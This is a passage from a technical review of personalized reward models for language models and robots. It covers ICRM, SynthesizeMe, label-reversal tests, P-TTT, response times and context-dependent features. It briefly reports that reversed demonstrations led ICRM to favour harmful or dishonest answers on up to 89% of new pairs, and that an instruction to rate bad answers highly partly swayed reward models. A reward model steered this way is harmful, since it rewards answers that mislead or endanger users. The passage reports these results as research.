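The softplus function, ln(1 + e^s), turns any number into a positive one. The value μ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that the person chooses w, and a larger τ means more certainty about that probability. The two values define a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. These parameters work like votes for and against w. If w's utility is 1.4 higher, μ is 0.80. The curve's standard deviation is then 0.20 when τ = 3 and 0.09 when τ = 18.

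In training, w is the answer the person chose, and the loss for N demonstrations is

loss = −E[ln p] + λ(N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(α0, β0))

where p is a probability drawn from the model's Beta distribution and λ(N) = λ/N. The first term favours a high probability for the chosen answer. The second pulls the curve towards a prior, Beta(α0, β0), which Hong and colleagues set to the flat curve Beta(1, 1). This pull weakens as the number of demonstrations grows.

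The two terms combine into a single divergence between the model's curve and Beta(α0 + 1/λ(N), β0), plus a constant. The loss is therefore smallest when these curves coincide:

μ* = (α0 + 1/λ(N)) / (α0 + β0 + 1/λ(N))

τ* = α0 + β0 + 1/λ(N)

With a flat prior and λ = 1, one demonstration gives μ* = 2/3 (0.67) and τ* = 3, while sixteen demonstrations give μ* = 17/18 (0.94) and τ* = 18. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a single comparison always falls as the margin grows. Here the best margin is finite, at 0.69 for one demonstration and 2.83 for sixteen. Hong and colleagues present this as protection against extreme scores, but their main experiments use λ = 0.1, which loosens the limit and raises μ* to 0.92 for one demonstration and 0.994 for sixteen.

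### Does the confidence reflect agreement?

With the prior and λ fixed, the optimal confidence τ* depends only on the number of demonstrations. Sixteen demonstrations that all favour short answers give the same τ* as sixteen that split evenly between short and long.

Agreement can still affect the mean. The formula for μ* assumes a known outcome, but a network has to predict without being given the person's choice, so its best output minimises the average loss over both outcomes. Suppose people with a given history choose answer A over B with probability q. With a flat prior, the same algebra gives Beta(1 + qN/λ, 1 + (1 − q)N/λ). For sixteen demonstrations, λ = 1 and q = 0.5, this is Beta(9, 9), a narrow curve centred on 0.5, and τ is still 18. In theory, then, disagreement should move μ towards 0.5 and leave τ unchanged.

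This is partly reasonable, because someone whose sixteen answers split evenly has told the model more than someone who has answered nothing, for whom the flat curve is appropriate. But counting demonstrations ignores their relevance, so sixteen choices between poems raise the optimal confidence about a computer program as much as sixteen choices between programs would. Hong and colleagues describe demonstrations from other prompts as evidence about a shared criterion, and explicitly not as repeated votes on the pair in question. But with λ = 1, the optimum counts each demonstration as a full vote.

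A trained network may not reach this optimum, and its confidence might respond to disagreement in practice. Hong's team did not test how the learned confidence relates to agreement among the demonstrations. They also assumed that their training data followed one consistent preference, so the network had little opportunity to learn what conflicting demonstrations mean.

The confidence output was used in one experiment, which trained a small language model on mathematics with softplus(s) × u as the reward. The model solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 51.4% after training with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% after training with a program that checked the final answers. The experiment didn't test a reward based on u alone, so the gain can't be attributed to the confidence output.

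### How much demonstrations change the scores

On RM-Bench, a test set covering chat, safety, code and mathematics, ICRM's average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. With a single demonstration, accuracy depended heavily on which one the model received, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points between runs on the chat questions.

An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no demonstrations, and ICRM needed 64 demonstrations to match that. Adding the same 64 to the ordinary model's input lowered its accuracy to 67.8%, which suggests that a reward model has to be trained with demonstrations to benefit from them. Like RewardBench, RM-Bench has an agreed right answer for every pair, so it doesn't test adaptation to one person's taste.

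Reversing the demonstrations is a more direct test. When Hong's team swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in comparisons about safety and helpfulness, ICRM followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs, even when this meant favouring harmful or dishonest answers. Other models that read comparisons respond much less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that reversing the labels changed 14% of initially correct predictions.

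Hong and colleagues also varied the share of reversed demonstrations from none to all in steps of 10%, and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. Their ideal was for the two percentages to match, so that reversing 30% of the demonstrations would reverse 30% of the choices. The average gap from this ideal was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, smaller than for a language model prompted to act as a judge.

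The test shows that ICRM responds gradually to mixed demonstrations, but an exact match isn't clearly the right target. Suppose someone follows the original preference 70% of the time on every kind of question. A model that correctly predicts 0.70 each time will rank the original preference first on every pair, rather than on 70% of them, so its gap will be 0.30. Across all eleven mixtures, its average gap would be at least 0.18, more than twice ICRM's. The target makes more sense if the person holds the reversed preference on 30% of topics, but then the model has to distinguish those topics from the rest.

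The penalty towards the flat prior seems to matter more than the Beta distribution. In a separate test with 32 demonstrations, the average gap was 0.26 for a plain Bradley–Terry model trained with demonstrations in its input, 0.25 for ICRM without the penalty, and 0.10 for full ICRM.

To test conflicting objectives, the team mixed demonstrations about harmless requests, which a chatbot should answer, with demonstrations about harmful ones, which it should refuse. Increasing the share about harmless requests raised accuracy on those requests and lowered it on harmful ones. The team summarised the trade-offs by the area under the curve of the best combinations of the two accuracies, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy on both. With 32 demonstrations, full ICRM reached 0.99. A score this high means that the two objectives hardly conflict, since a chatbot can answer harmless requests and refuse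 harmful ones. On a harder test set, where helpfulness and safety conflicted in the choice between two answers, the area was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the plain Bradley–Terry version.

Demonstrations also make the input longer. ICRM was trained on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long history of long answers can exceed that. VPL can encode a history once and reuse the resulting vector for later scores.

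### Summarising the history in words

A written summary is also compact, and people can read it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes one from a user's comparisons. The main difficulty was that a choice doesn't reveal its reason. For example, someone might pick path B only because it is quieter.

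SynthesizeMe first prompts a language model to guess which answer the user chose in each comparison and explain why. It discards the explanations that came with wrong guesses. It repeats this for ten random subsets of the user's history and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The language model uses these explanations to write a short description of the user, called a persona. SynthesizeMe then searches for the past comparisons that are most useful alongside the persona. The persona and these comparisons go into the input of a language model that acts as a judge, or of a reward model trained to use them.

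These checks remove some bad explanations, but they are weak when data are scarce. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, so many wrong explanations pass the first check. If the second check has only three comparisons, a worthless set of explanations has a one in eight chance of predicting all three. Among ten such sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one predicts all three.

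Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), most of whom had fewer than 25 comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, it raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The selected comparisons alone also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone gave 53.7%. On PRISM, the comparisons did slightly better without the persona than with it.

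The persona was more useful to an eight-billion-parameter model. On Chatbot Arena, that model scored 53.7% with no personal information, 55.1% with comparisons alone and 61.6% with comparisons and a persona. The 61.6% result used instructions for writing personas that the team had optimised with the larger model. The persona may have helped the larger model less because that model could already infer the same information from the comparisons. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

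Written personas do have an advantage over latent vectors when a developer changes models, because another language model can read a persona, while a latent vector works only with the reward model that trained with it. Ryan's team tried SynthesizeMe with seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on both data sets, and it improved accuracy in 12 of the 14 cases. In separate tests, prompts written by one model generally worked when another model judged with them.

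A summary can also leave out the quantities that a choice depends on. "Likes fast service but is careful around electronics" describes both the host and the guest, but the host takes the fast path 55% of the time and the guest only 20%. The selected comparisons in SynthesizeMe's output can restore some of this information, which may be why they contributed more than the persona did with the larger model.

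*Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuned Summaries* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, which trains the summary writer by reinforcement learning. SynthesizeMe leaves the writer's weights fixed and searches only for better instructions and examples. Wang and colleagues cite PLUS for another possible advantage of summaries over latent vectors: language models learn mostly from text and may struggle to use a vector.

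A readable summary can still be inaccurate. Ryan's team compared the personas with the sentence or two that PRISM's users had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model strongly matched the right user's statement. When the team paired users with random personas, the figure was still 46% to 47%, so much of the personas' content was general enough to fit many people. Users can at least notice and correct a wrong persona, which they can hardly do with a latent vector.

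## Do models that read comparisons notice which option was chosen?

When a reward model reads past comparisons as text, a person's history and that of the imaginary opposite used in SPL differ only in which options are labeled "chosen" and "rejected". A model that ignores those labels will score new options identically for both.

### The label-reversal test

Wang and colleagues tested this with two small language models, of half a billion and one billion parameters. They had trained both to score an answer after reading four of a simulated user's past comparisons. One data set, UF-P-2, has the same two types of user as the VPL experiments, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones. For each test case, the team swapped the labels in some or all of the four comparisons without changing the texts.

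The team kept only cases where the swap should change the prediction. The simulated users follow known rules, so the team could list every type of user who could have produced the altered history. A case counted only if at least one type fitted, every type that fitted would prefer the other answer, and the model's original prediction was correct. A model that used the labels perfectly would therefore change its prediction every time. The two models did so in 14.05% of cases on average, and the smaller one did so in only 6.8% of cases on UF-P-2.

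On UF-P-2, this result is closely tied to poor accuracy. A reward model shared by all users scores 49.9% there, so the two types of user probably disagree on almost every pair, and a model that ignores the labels will do little better. The smaller model reached 53.3% on held-out pairs.

### Overlooked labels or memorised histories?

The same model reached 97.06% on its training pairs, compared with 48.44% when trained without histories. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the histories, but not the labels in them. They suggest that it relies on easier cues, such as which questions the user had asked before.

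A gap between 97% and 53% is also a common sign of overfitting, and the team's data makes one kind of overfitting easy. The four past comparisons in each training example came from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million different sets. With only about 7,500 training examples, nearly every example had its own set. A network can memorise which answer goes with each set without looking at the labels, but this doesn't help with a new pair. The chance-level accuracy without histories fits this explanation, because it suggests that most target pairs appeared in training with both answers, once for each type of user, so only the history could distinguish them.

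The low flip rate has two possible explanations. Small models may be unable to connect the word "chosen" with the right answer in a long input, or they may be able to but training never required it. Drawing a fresh set of past comparisons every time a target pair comes up in training could test this, because it would make memorising much harder. If the flip rate then rose, the second explanation would be the better one.

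Wang and colleagues also added an instruction to the input, in both training and testing, to pay attention to the labels. The smaller model's flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, a version with four types of user. The team considers this a hint that the difficulty is intrinsic to reading comparisons from the input. But an instruction that appears in every example does nothing to discourage memorising, so the result is also consistent with memorising.

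Results from other models suggest that the limit is not intrinsic. ICRM followed reversed demonstrations on up to 89% of new pairs. Earlier research on text classification found that model size and training both affect whether models follow reversed examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), models received examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative, and only larger models were able to follow them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions had weakened this ability. Further training that made models treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it, even though that training contained no flipped labels. More examples may not be enough for smaller models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work in which they struggled even with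 hundreds.

These classification experiments are only a rough guide, because their models had to override what they already knew about words like "positive", whereas neither type of user in UF-P-2 is the default. Still, the 14% figure is best read as a result about small models trained on fairly few examples. It doesn't show that reading comparisons from the input can't work.

### Writing the labels into the weights

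Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), a method that forces the model to use the labels. In test-time training, a model updates a small set of its own weights, called fast weights, while it processes an input. P-TTT computes these updates from the user's past comparisons, and the labels determine the direction of each update.

A transformer alternates attention layers with small feed-forward networks. Each feed-forward network turns its input into a long vector k, then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce its output. P-TTT changes only W, and only in every sixth layer. The other weights stay the same for all users.

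For each past comparison, the model reads the prompt with the chosen answer and, separately, the prompt with the rejected answer. It records the vector k at the last token of each, where k can summarise the whole text. These two vectors are k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. The update also needs a direction v that stands for "higher reward". P-TTT derives it from the reward head, the final vector v_r that the model multiplies with its internal representation to get a score. The loss for one comparison is

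loss = v · (W k⁻) − v · (W k⁺)

It falls when the chosen answer's output points further along v and the rejected answer's output points less far along it. The gradient doesn't depend on the current W, so a single formula gives the update, with step size η:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The model can apply this during an ordinary forward pass, without the backpropagation that fine-tuning needs. To score a new answer, it drops the comparisons from the input and uses the user's version of W at the answer's last token. This made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than keeping them in the input.

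In a model with a single block, the margin between new answers A and B changes by

c × Σ (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · (k_A − k_B)

where the sum runs over the past comparisons and c is η times v_r · v. An answer gains reward if it resembles the answers the user chose more than the ones they rejected. Swapping the labels in every comparison exchanges k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of every term. The margin then changes by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction.

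The coffee robot can illustrate this if k consists of speed and clearance and c is 1. Suppose the robot has the host's weights, (2, 1), and must choose between path C (speed 0.8, clearance 0.3) and path D (speed 0.6, clearance 0.6). C leads by 0.1. The guest's earlier choice of B over A contributes a difference of (−0.4, 0.6), and the difference between C and D is (0.2, −0.3). The dot product of these differences is −0.26, so the margin becomes −0.16 and the robot takes D. If the label were reversed, the margin would be 0.36 and the robot would take C.

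If C had started with a lead of 0.5, the robot would have taken C in both cases. Opposite changes in the margin therefore don't guarantee opposite predictions. That may be one reason P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81% and not 100%. Another is that the proof covers one block, while the real models adapt several layers that affect each other.

The smaller model's accuracy on UF-P-2 rose to 75.4%. Replacing the loss with one designed for next-word prediction lowered accuracy to 50.1%, so updating weights at test time doesn't help unless the updates use the labels. A variant that could still read the history while scoring had an accuracy of 75.8%. If that variant was also trained with the history in view, it could have memorised sets of comparisons as before, yet it predicted new pairs well. Perhaps models fall back on memorising when the labels are hard to extract from text, in which case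 both explanations of the low flip rate are partly right.

P-TTT's update adds the full difference after every comparison, so ten identical answers move the margin ten times as far as one. A step of logistic regression, by contrast, moves the weights only slightly after an answer it already predicted with confidence. The rest of the network can learn to allow for P-TTT's full-sized updates when every history has four comparisons, as in these experiments, but much longer histories might push the scores too far.

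### A claim that comparisons are not enough

*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that test-time training reduces to linear attention when the updated part is a single linear layer and the loss is an inner product. Linear attention is a simplified form of attention in which each past example counts in proportion to its inner product with the new one. P-TTT's loss is an inner product, so in a single block P-TTT relies on a sum of the differences between options, with the sign of each difference set by its label. A model that Sun and colleagues analyse relies on the same sum.

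Sun and colleagues argue that this kind of adaptation must fail for some people when it has only binary choices to learn from. They write that adapting in context to unseen people is then "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data".

In their notation, θ stands for one person's user weights and φ for the difference in features between the two options of a comparison. The margin is φ · θ. The label z is +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. Their transformer has one linear-attention layer, which predicts the answer to a new comparison φ_q as

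P(z_q = 1) = σ(mᵀ U φ_q), with m = (1/N) Σ z_i φ_i

The vector m is the average of the person's N feature differences, each with the sign of its label. Training adjusts only the matrix U, which is the same for everybody. The model in effect estimates the person's weights as Uᵀm.

For a comparison with margin x, the average label is σ(x) − σ(−x), which equals tanh(x/2). As the person answers more questions, m therefore approaches

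μ(θ) = E[tanh(φ · θ / 2) φ]

which Sun and colleagues call the preference moment. Correct predictions for everyone would require Uᵀμ(θ) = θ for every possible θ. But tanh flattens out for large margins, so μ(θ) grows more and more slowly as preferences get stronger, and multiplying by a fixed matrix can't undo that curve.

The first theorem shows that training has a unique best U, so poor optimisation can't explain the failure. The second shows that for some distributions of people and comparisons, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for at least one person, even with unlimited training data and unlimited answers.

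### What the choices still reveal

The second theorem identifies a limit of this model, but it doesn't show that the choices lack the necessary information. The check that follows is independent reasoning, not taken from Sun and colleagues.

The preference moment is the gradient of E[2 ln cosh(φ · θ / 2)]. This function is strictly convex when the feature differences span the space, that is, when any change in a person's weights would change the margin of some comparison. A strictly convex function has a different gradient at every point, so two people with different weights always have different preference moments, and θ can in principle be recovered from μ(θ).

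Ordinary logistic regression does this from the same labels. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which Sun and colleagues cite, includes the standard result that logistic regression on choices alone converges to the person's weights as choices accumulate, up to a constant factor that reflects how cautiously the person decides.

An example with one feature shows where the linear model goes wrong. Let φ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that μ(θ) = tanh(θ/2). For someone with θ = 1, the preference moment is 0.462, and multiplying it by 2.16 recovers θ. For someone with θ = 4, the moment is 0.964, and the same multiplier gives 2.09 instead of 4. The model therefore predicts that this person will choose their preferred option 89% of the time, but they choose it 98% of the time. More answers won't close the gap, because the error comes from the single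 linear read-out. Logistic regression recovers the correct θ, because the log-odds of a 98.2% choice rate are 4.

In this example, the read-out still ranks the options correctly and only gets the probabilities wrong. With several features, it can also rank the wrong option first. Suppose the coffee robot asks only questions that change one feature from 0 to 1, half about speed and half about clearance. A read-out that scales each feature separately can return the host's weights, (2, 1), exactly. For someone who has the host's tastes but chooses more consistently, with weights (6, 3), the same read-out returns (2.61, 1.96). This person prefers path A to path B by 0.6, but the robot puts B ahead by 0.13.

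How much this matters depends on the questions. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero, for example, one matrix recovers the direction of everyone's weights exactly and gets only the scale wrong, so the ranking of options is correct for every new person. P-TTT in a single block has the same kind of linear read-out, but it may be able to learn features that reduce the problem.

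Larger transformers can fit a logistic regression to the examples in their input instead of relying on one linear read-out. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) constructs one that does this by approximately carrying out Newton's method, a standard fitting procedure. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct one in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent. They also show that training a single layer and applying it repeatedly can produce such a model. Their result recovers only the direction of the weights, and it assumes labels without noise, so it doesn't cover people who sometimes contradict themselves. Still, both constructions show that some transformers can use binary labels.

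A suitable transformer exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Sun and colleagues simulated people from two clusters of user weights, trained models on them, and tested the models on people from a third cluster. Accuracy fell from 93.6% on familiar kinds of people to 78.3% on the new kind for the linear-attention model, and from 92.5% to 69.4% for GPT-2, a standard transformer with 124 million parameters. The team concludes that the problem lies in the labels, since a more capable model had it too.

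A simpler explanation is that both models learned to recognise the two familiar clusters. GPT-2 lost more accuracy than the model restricted to a linear read-out, even though GPT-2 has no such restriction. Ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would have shown how much of the drop could come from the labels, but the experiments didn't include it.

### Using response times

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up in a person's mind with random fluctuations. On average, the evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the margin. The person decides when it reaches either of two thresholds, one for each option. If we ignore the time taken, the model gives the same choice probabilities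 as Bradley–Terry.

With thresholds at +½ and −½, the average label for a comparison is E[z] = tanh(φ · θ / 2), and the average decision time is E[t] = tanh(φ · θ / 2) / (2 φ · θ). Dividing one by the other removes the tanh:

φ · θ = E[z] / (2 E[t])

For a margin of 1, the average label is 0.462 and the average time is 0.231, in the model's units. For a margin of 4, they are 0.964 and 0.121. The formula recovers the margins of 1 and 4 from these averages. If the transformer receives z/t instead of z, its average becomes proportional to θ, and a single matrix can recover anyone's weights.

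But the formula needs averages, and one person usually answers each question only once. Sun and colleagues average the labels and times of several annotators who share the same weights, and their guarantee depends on the number of these annotators, but a new user has no such group. In the drift-diffusion model, the average of z/(2t) over single answers is 1.79 for a margin of 1 and 5.86 for a margin of 4. A read-out calibrated at a margin of 1 would therefore give 3.28 for a margin of 4, which is closer than the 2.09 from choices alone but still too low. Echenique and colleagues derive a different function of response time that gives the right margin on average, even from single answers. It requires a good estimate of the threshold, and their method for estimating the threshold assumes it is the same for everyone.

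Response times are most useful for learning faster. Someone with a margin of 4 chooses their preferred option 98.2% of the time, and someone with a margin of 6 does so 99.8% of the time. In 16 answers, both will probably choose it every time, so their choices alone barely distinguish them. The drift-diffusion model predicts that the second person decides about 30% faster, and every answer provides some evidence of that difference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* supports this in theory and in simulations. Response times improved estimates mainly for strong preferences. For weak ones, they added little but did no harm.

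In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, response times raised accuracy on the new cluster from 78.3% to 89.1% for linear attention and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2. On familiar kinds of people, accuracy fell by six points for linear attention and two points for GPT-2. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so a test on real people matters more.

The team used an existing experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. They treated a small group of participants as the unseen people and trained GPT-2 on the rest. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

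| Past choices in the input | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | Unseen people, choices only | Unseen people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

With 16 past choices, adding response times improved accuracy on unseen people by more than seven points, bringing it close to the accuracy on familiar people. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than learning someone's tastes from scratch, because the participants had already rated every food and the model's features came from those ratings. The model only had to learn how each person combined their ratings of the two foods in a pair.

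Response times are harder to use with language models. Echenique and colleagues point out that standard preference data sets don't record them, although doing so would take little effort. Recording them may not be enough. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, describes a way to use response times to rank comparisons by strength of preference. With simulated times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a data set of real judgements about language-model answers, response times didn't help. Agreement between four annotators, another measure of strength, improved accuracy on a separate test set by three points.

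The MultiPref annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured how long they took to choose. Even without these tasks, someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading and may be interrupted. Response times are more promising for short options that people can take in at a glance, such as two paths across a kitchen.

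## How can a reward depend on the situation?

Suppose the coffee robot can reach the counter by a direct path close to the stove or by a detour around it. The host has always preferred the direct path, but one evening chooses the detour. The host may have become more cautious, in which case the user weights have changed. Or the stove may be on, in which case the host cares about safety as much as before, but safety now depends on distance from the stove. A robot with no input for heat can represent only the first explanation, so it raises the weight on distance and takes the detour the next morning even though the stove is cold.

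No fixed weights can prevent this. Suppose the direct path has speed 0.9 and stove distance 0.5, and the detour has speed 0.5 and stove distance 1, the maximum. The direct path's margin over the detour is 0.4 × w1 − 0.5 × w2, which is the same at every temperature.

### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, let the context change the feature and leave the weights alone. A calibrated feature is a small neural network f_i that takes a base feature φ_i, such as stove distance, together with the state s of the robot and its surroundings. It returns a reshaped value between 0 and 1:

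φ′_i(s) = f_i(φ_i(s), s)

The reward is a weighted sum of these values. In the team's experiments, the state is a list of 23 numbers that describe the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of nearby objects, and two contextual facts, such as the stove's heat and how full the cup is. The network has to learn which of these numbers matter for its feature.

To simulate users, the team wrote down the correct reshaping as a formula. For stove distance d and heat h, both from 0 to 1, the calibrated value is 1 if h = 0 and otherwise

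(d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. This gives the following values:

| Heat | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

In this example, the host has weights of 2 on speed and 1 on calibrated distance, and the guest has weights of 1 and 3. When the stove is cold, the direct path scores higher than the detour by 0.8 for the host and 0.4 for the guest. At a heat of 0.2, the direct path still leads by 0.33 for the host, but the detour leads by 1.01 for the guest. At full heat, the detour leads by 0.2 for the host and 2.6 for the guest. The robot therefore switches to the detour at a lower heat for the guest than for the host, even though each person's weights stay the same.

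A weight on distance that rises with heat could capture part of this effect, but it couldn't make the reward nonlinear in distance. In the row for a heat of 0.5, for example, moving from a distance of 0.5 to 0.8 raises the reward much more than moving from 0.8 to 1.

### Questions about one feature

A person's choice between two paths depends on their weights as well as on the heat, so ordinary comparisons are an inefficient way to learn about either. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore introduce the contextual feature query, which shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature. If the hand is at distance 0.5 from a cold stove in one state and at 0.8 from a very hot stove in the other, the simulated user picks the first (1 against 0.24), even though the hand is closer to the stove. The host and the guest can agree on this while disagreeing about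 speed, and their answers stay useful when the next task calls for different weights.

People can also answer that the two states are equal, for example when the stove is off in both. The network learns from all the answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, using the calibrated values of the two states as scores. For an "equal" answer, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which is lowest when the two values match. The network could eventually learn the same thing from forced choices, but it would need many answers. The team gave "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others in training.

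The robot then keeps the calibrated features fixed and learns the user weights from ordinary comparisons. The answers to these comparisons depend on the exact feature values, while the contextual answers mostly reveal the order of those values. For example, at a heat of 0.2, the guest prefers the detour if the direct path's calibrated value is below 0.87, and the host prefers it only if that value is below 0.2. A network that ranks all the states correctly can therefore still make the robot choose the wrong path if the spacing between its values is wrong.

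### What the simulated tests measured

In the experiments, a simulated robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Each of these three tasks had three features. For each task, the team tested ten rewards that were not used to train the baselines. Each reward was a weighted sum of the correct calibrated features. One baseline network learned from a single reward, and the others learned a shared representation from 10, 25 or 50 training rewards at once. Every method received 100 answers in advance, or 300 when context affected all three features, and then a few comparisons for each new reward.

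In the block task, when context affected only the stove feature, the method reached 80.2% pairwise accuracy with five comparisons, compared with 65.3% for the best baseline. The claimed gain of "up to 15%" comes from this result. When context affected all three features, the gains with five or ten comparisons ranged from 3.9 to 9.8 points. These smaller gains are the fairer comparison because, in the single-feature tests, the method knew which feature to ask about and spent all 100 answers on it, while the baselines had to learn which feature context affected. The baseline with 50 training rewards had only two answers for each.

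The team also reports matching the baselines' accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries, but this count excludes the answers collected in advance. Suppose each new reward takes 5 comparisons with calibrated features and 50 with a baseline. Including the initial 100 for both methods, the totals are 105 and 150 for one new reward, and 150 and 600 for ten. The reduction is therefore modest for a robot that will learn a single task, but large for one that will learn many tasks from the same person.

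### Teaching by real people

Twelve people then taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 queries per feature, which the team expected to take eight to ten minutes. Each participant rated how well maps of the resulting feature values matched their own preference, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the unmodified feature, 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so 50 queries may be enough. But participants rated maps rather than a robot's behaviour, and none of the maps came from a competing method.

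Their written descriptions also cast some doubt on the idea that context works the same way whatever a person values. For stove distance, seven of the twelve participants gave roughly the same rule, and the other five each had their own. One wanted more distance from a hotter stove except when the robot was holding a spatula. Another participant's calibrated features kept the robot away from the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. A calibrated feature can carry over between one person's tasks, but a new person may need to correct it or teach it again.

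The method's main assumption is that the relevant features are known. Someone must supply base features that people can understand, because a person can't say whether a robot respects a feature they can't interpret. The state must also include the context, so a robot without a heat reading can't learn the stove rule. Even with the reading, the simulated robots often failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. Heat varied continuously in those tests, so randomly chosen states almost never had a heat of exactly 0. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest choosing the queries more deliberately.

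### Contexts that a prompt leaves open

A prompt to a language model usually leaves out much of the situation. "Why is the sky blue?" could come from a physics student or from the parent of a five-year-old. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split the problem in two. One part estimates p(z | x), the probability of each context z given the prompt x. The other scores the answers in a given context. The overall margin between two answers is

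margin(x) = Σ p(z | x) × margin(x, z)

Suppose the probability is 0.7 that the student is asking and 0.3 that the parent is. The reward for a technical answer is 2 points higher than for a simple one if the student is asking, and 3 points lower if the parent is. The expected margin is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 in favour of the technical answer. A model with the right margins but probabilities of 0.4 for the student and 0.6 for the parent would get −1.0 and choose the simple answer.

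Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in the overall margin is at most the sum of two terms:

Σ p(z | x) × |error in margin(x, z)| + Σ |estimated margin(x, z)| × |error in p(z | x)|

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.5, which equals the error. If a model can score answers well once it has the context, the remaining problem is to find the context. But making contexts more specific only moves the difficulty from scoring answers to finding the context. For example, the context "the preferred answer is A" makes scoring trivial, but guessing that context is as hard as the original problem.

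Making contexts explicit also lets developers choose how to combine them. The formula above averages the margins, so it accounts for the strength of each preference, unlike the Borda count of a pooled model.

### How far models use a stated context

To test the scoring part, the team built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data sets, in which every pair of answers comes with two contexts that reverse the preference, so a model that ignores the context can't beat 50% accuracy. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if the stated criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if it is the effect on the food industry. A second version of the data replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and human checkers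 agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a sample.

The team also added contexts to real votes from Chatbot Arena. In one condition, GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers. In another, it also used the user's choice of answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Arena, no context | Arena, guessed context | Arena, context written after seeing the choice |
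|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| The same model, further trained on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

Further training made the Mistral model much better at using a context, but on real votes a guessed context added only about one point. The last column shows how much a good context might add, though a description written after seeing the choice can reveal it. On real votes, the trained model's bottleneck is therefore finding the context rather than using it.

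Models without this training sometimes fail to follow even blunt instructions. An instruction in the context to rate bad answers highly should have reversed most of a model's choices, but UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, still agreed with 71.9% of the Arena votes, down from 77.1% without the instruction. The further-trained Mistral model's agreement dropped to 51.8%, which is better but far from a full reversal.

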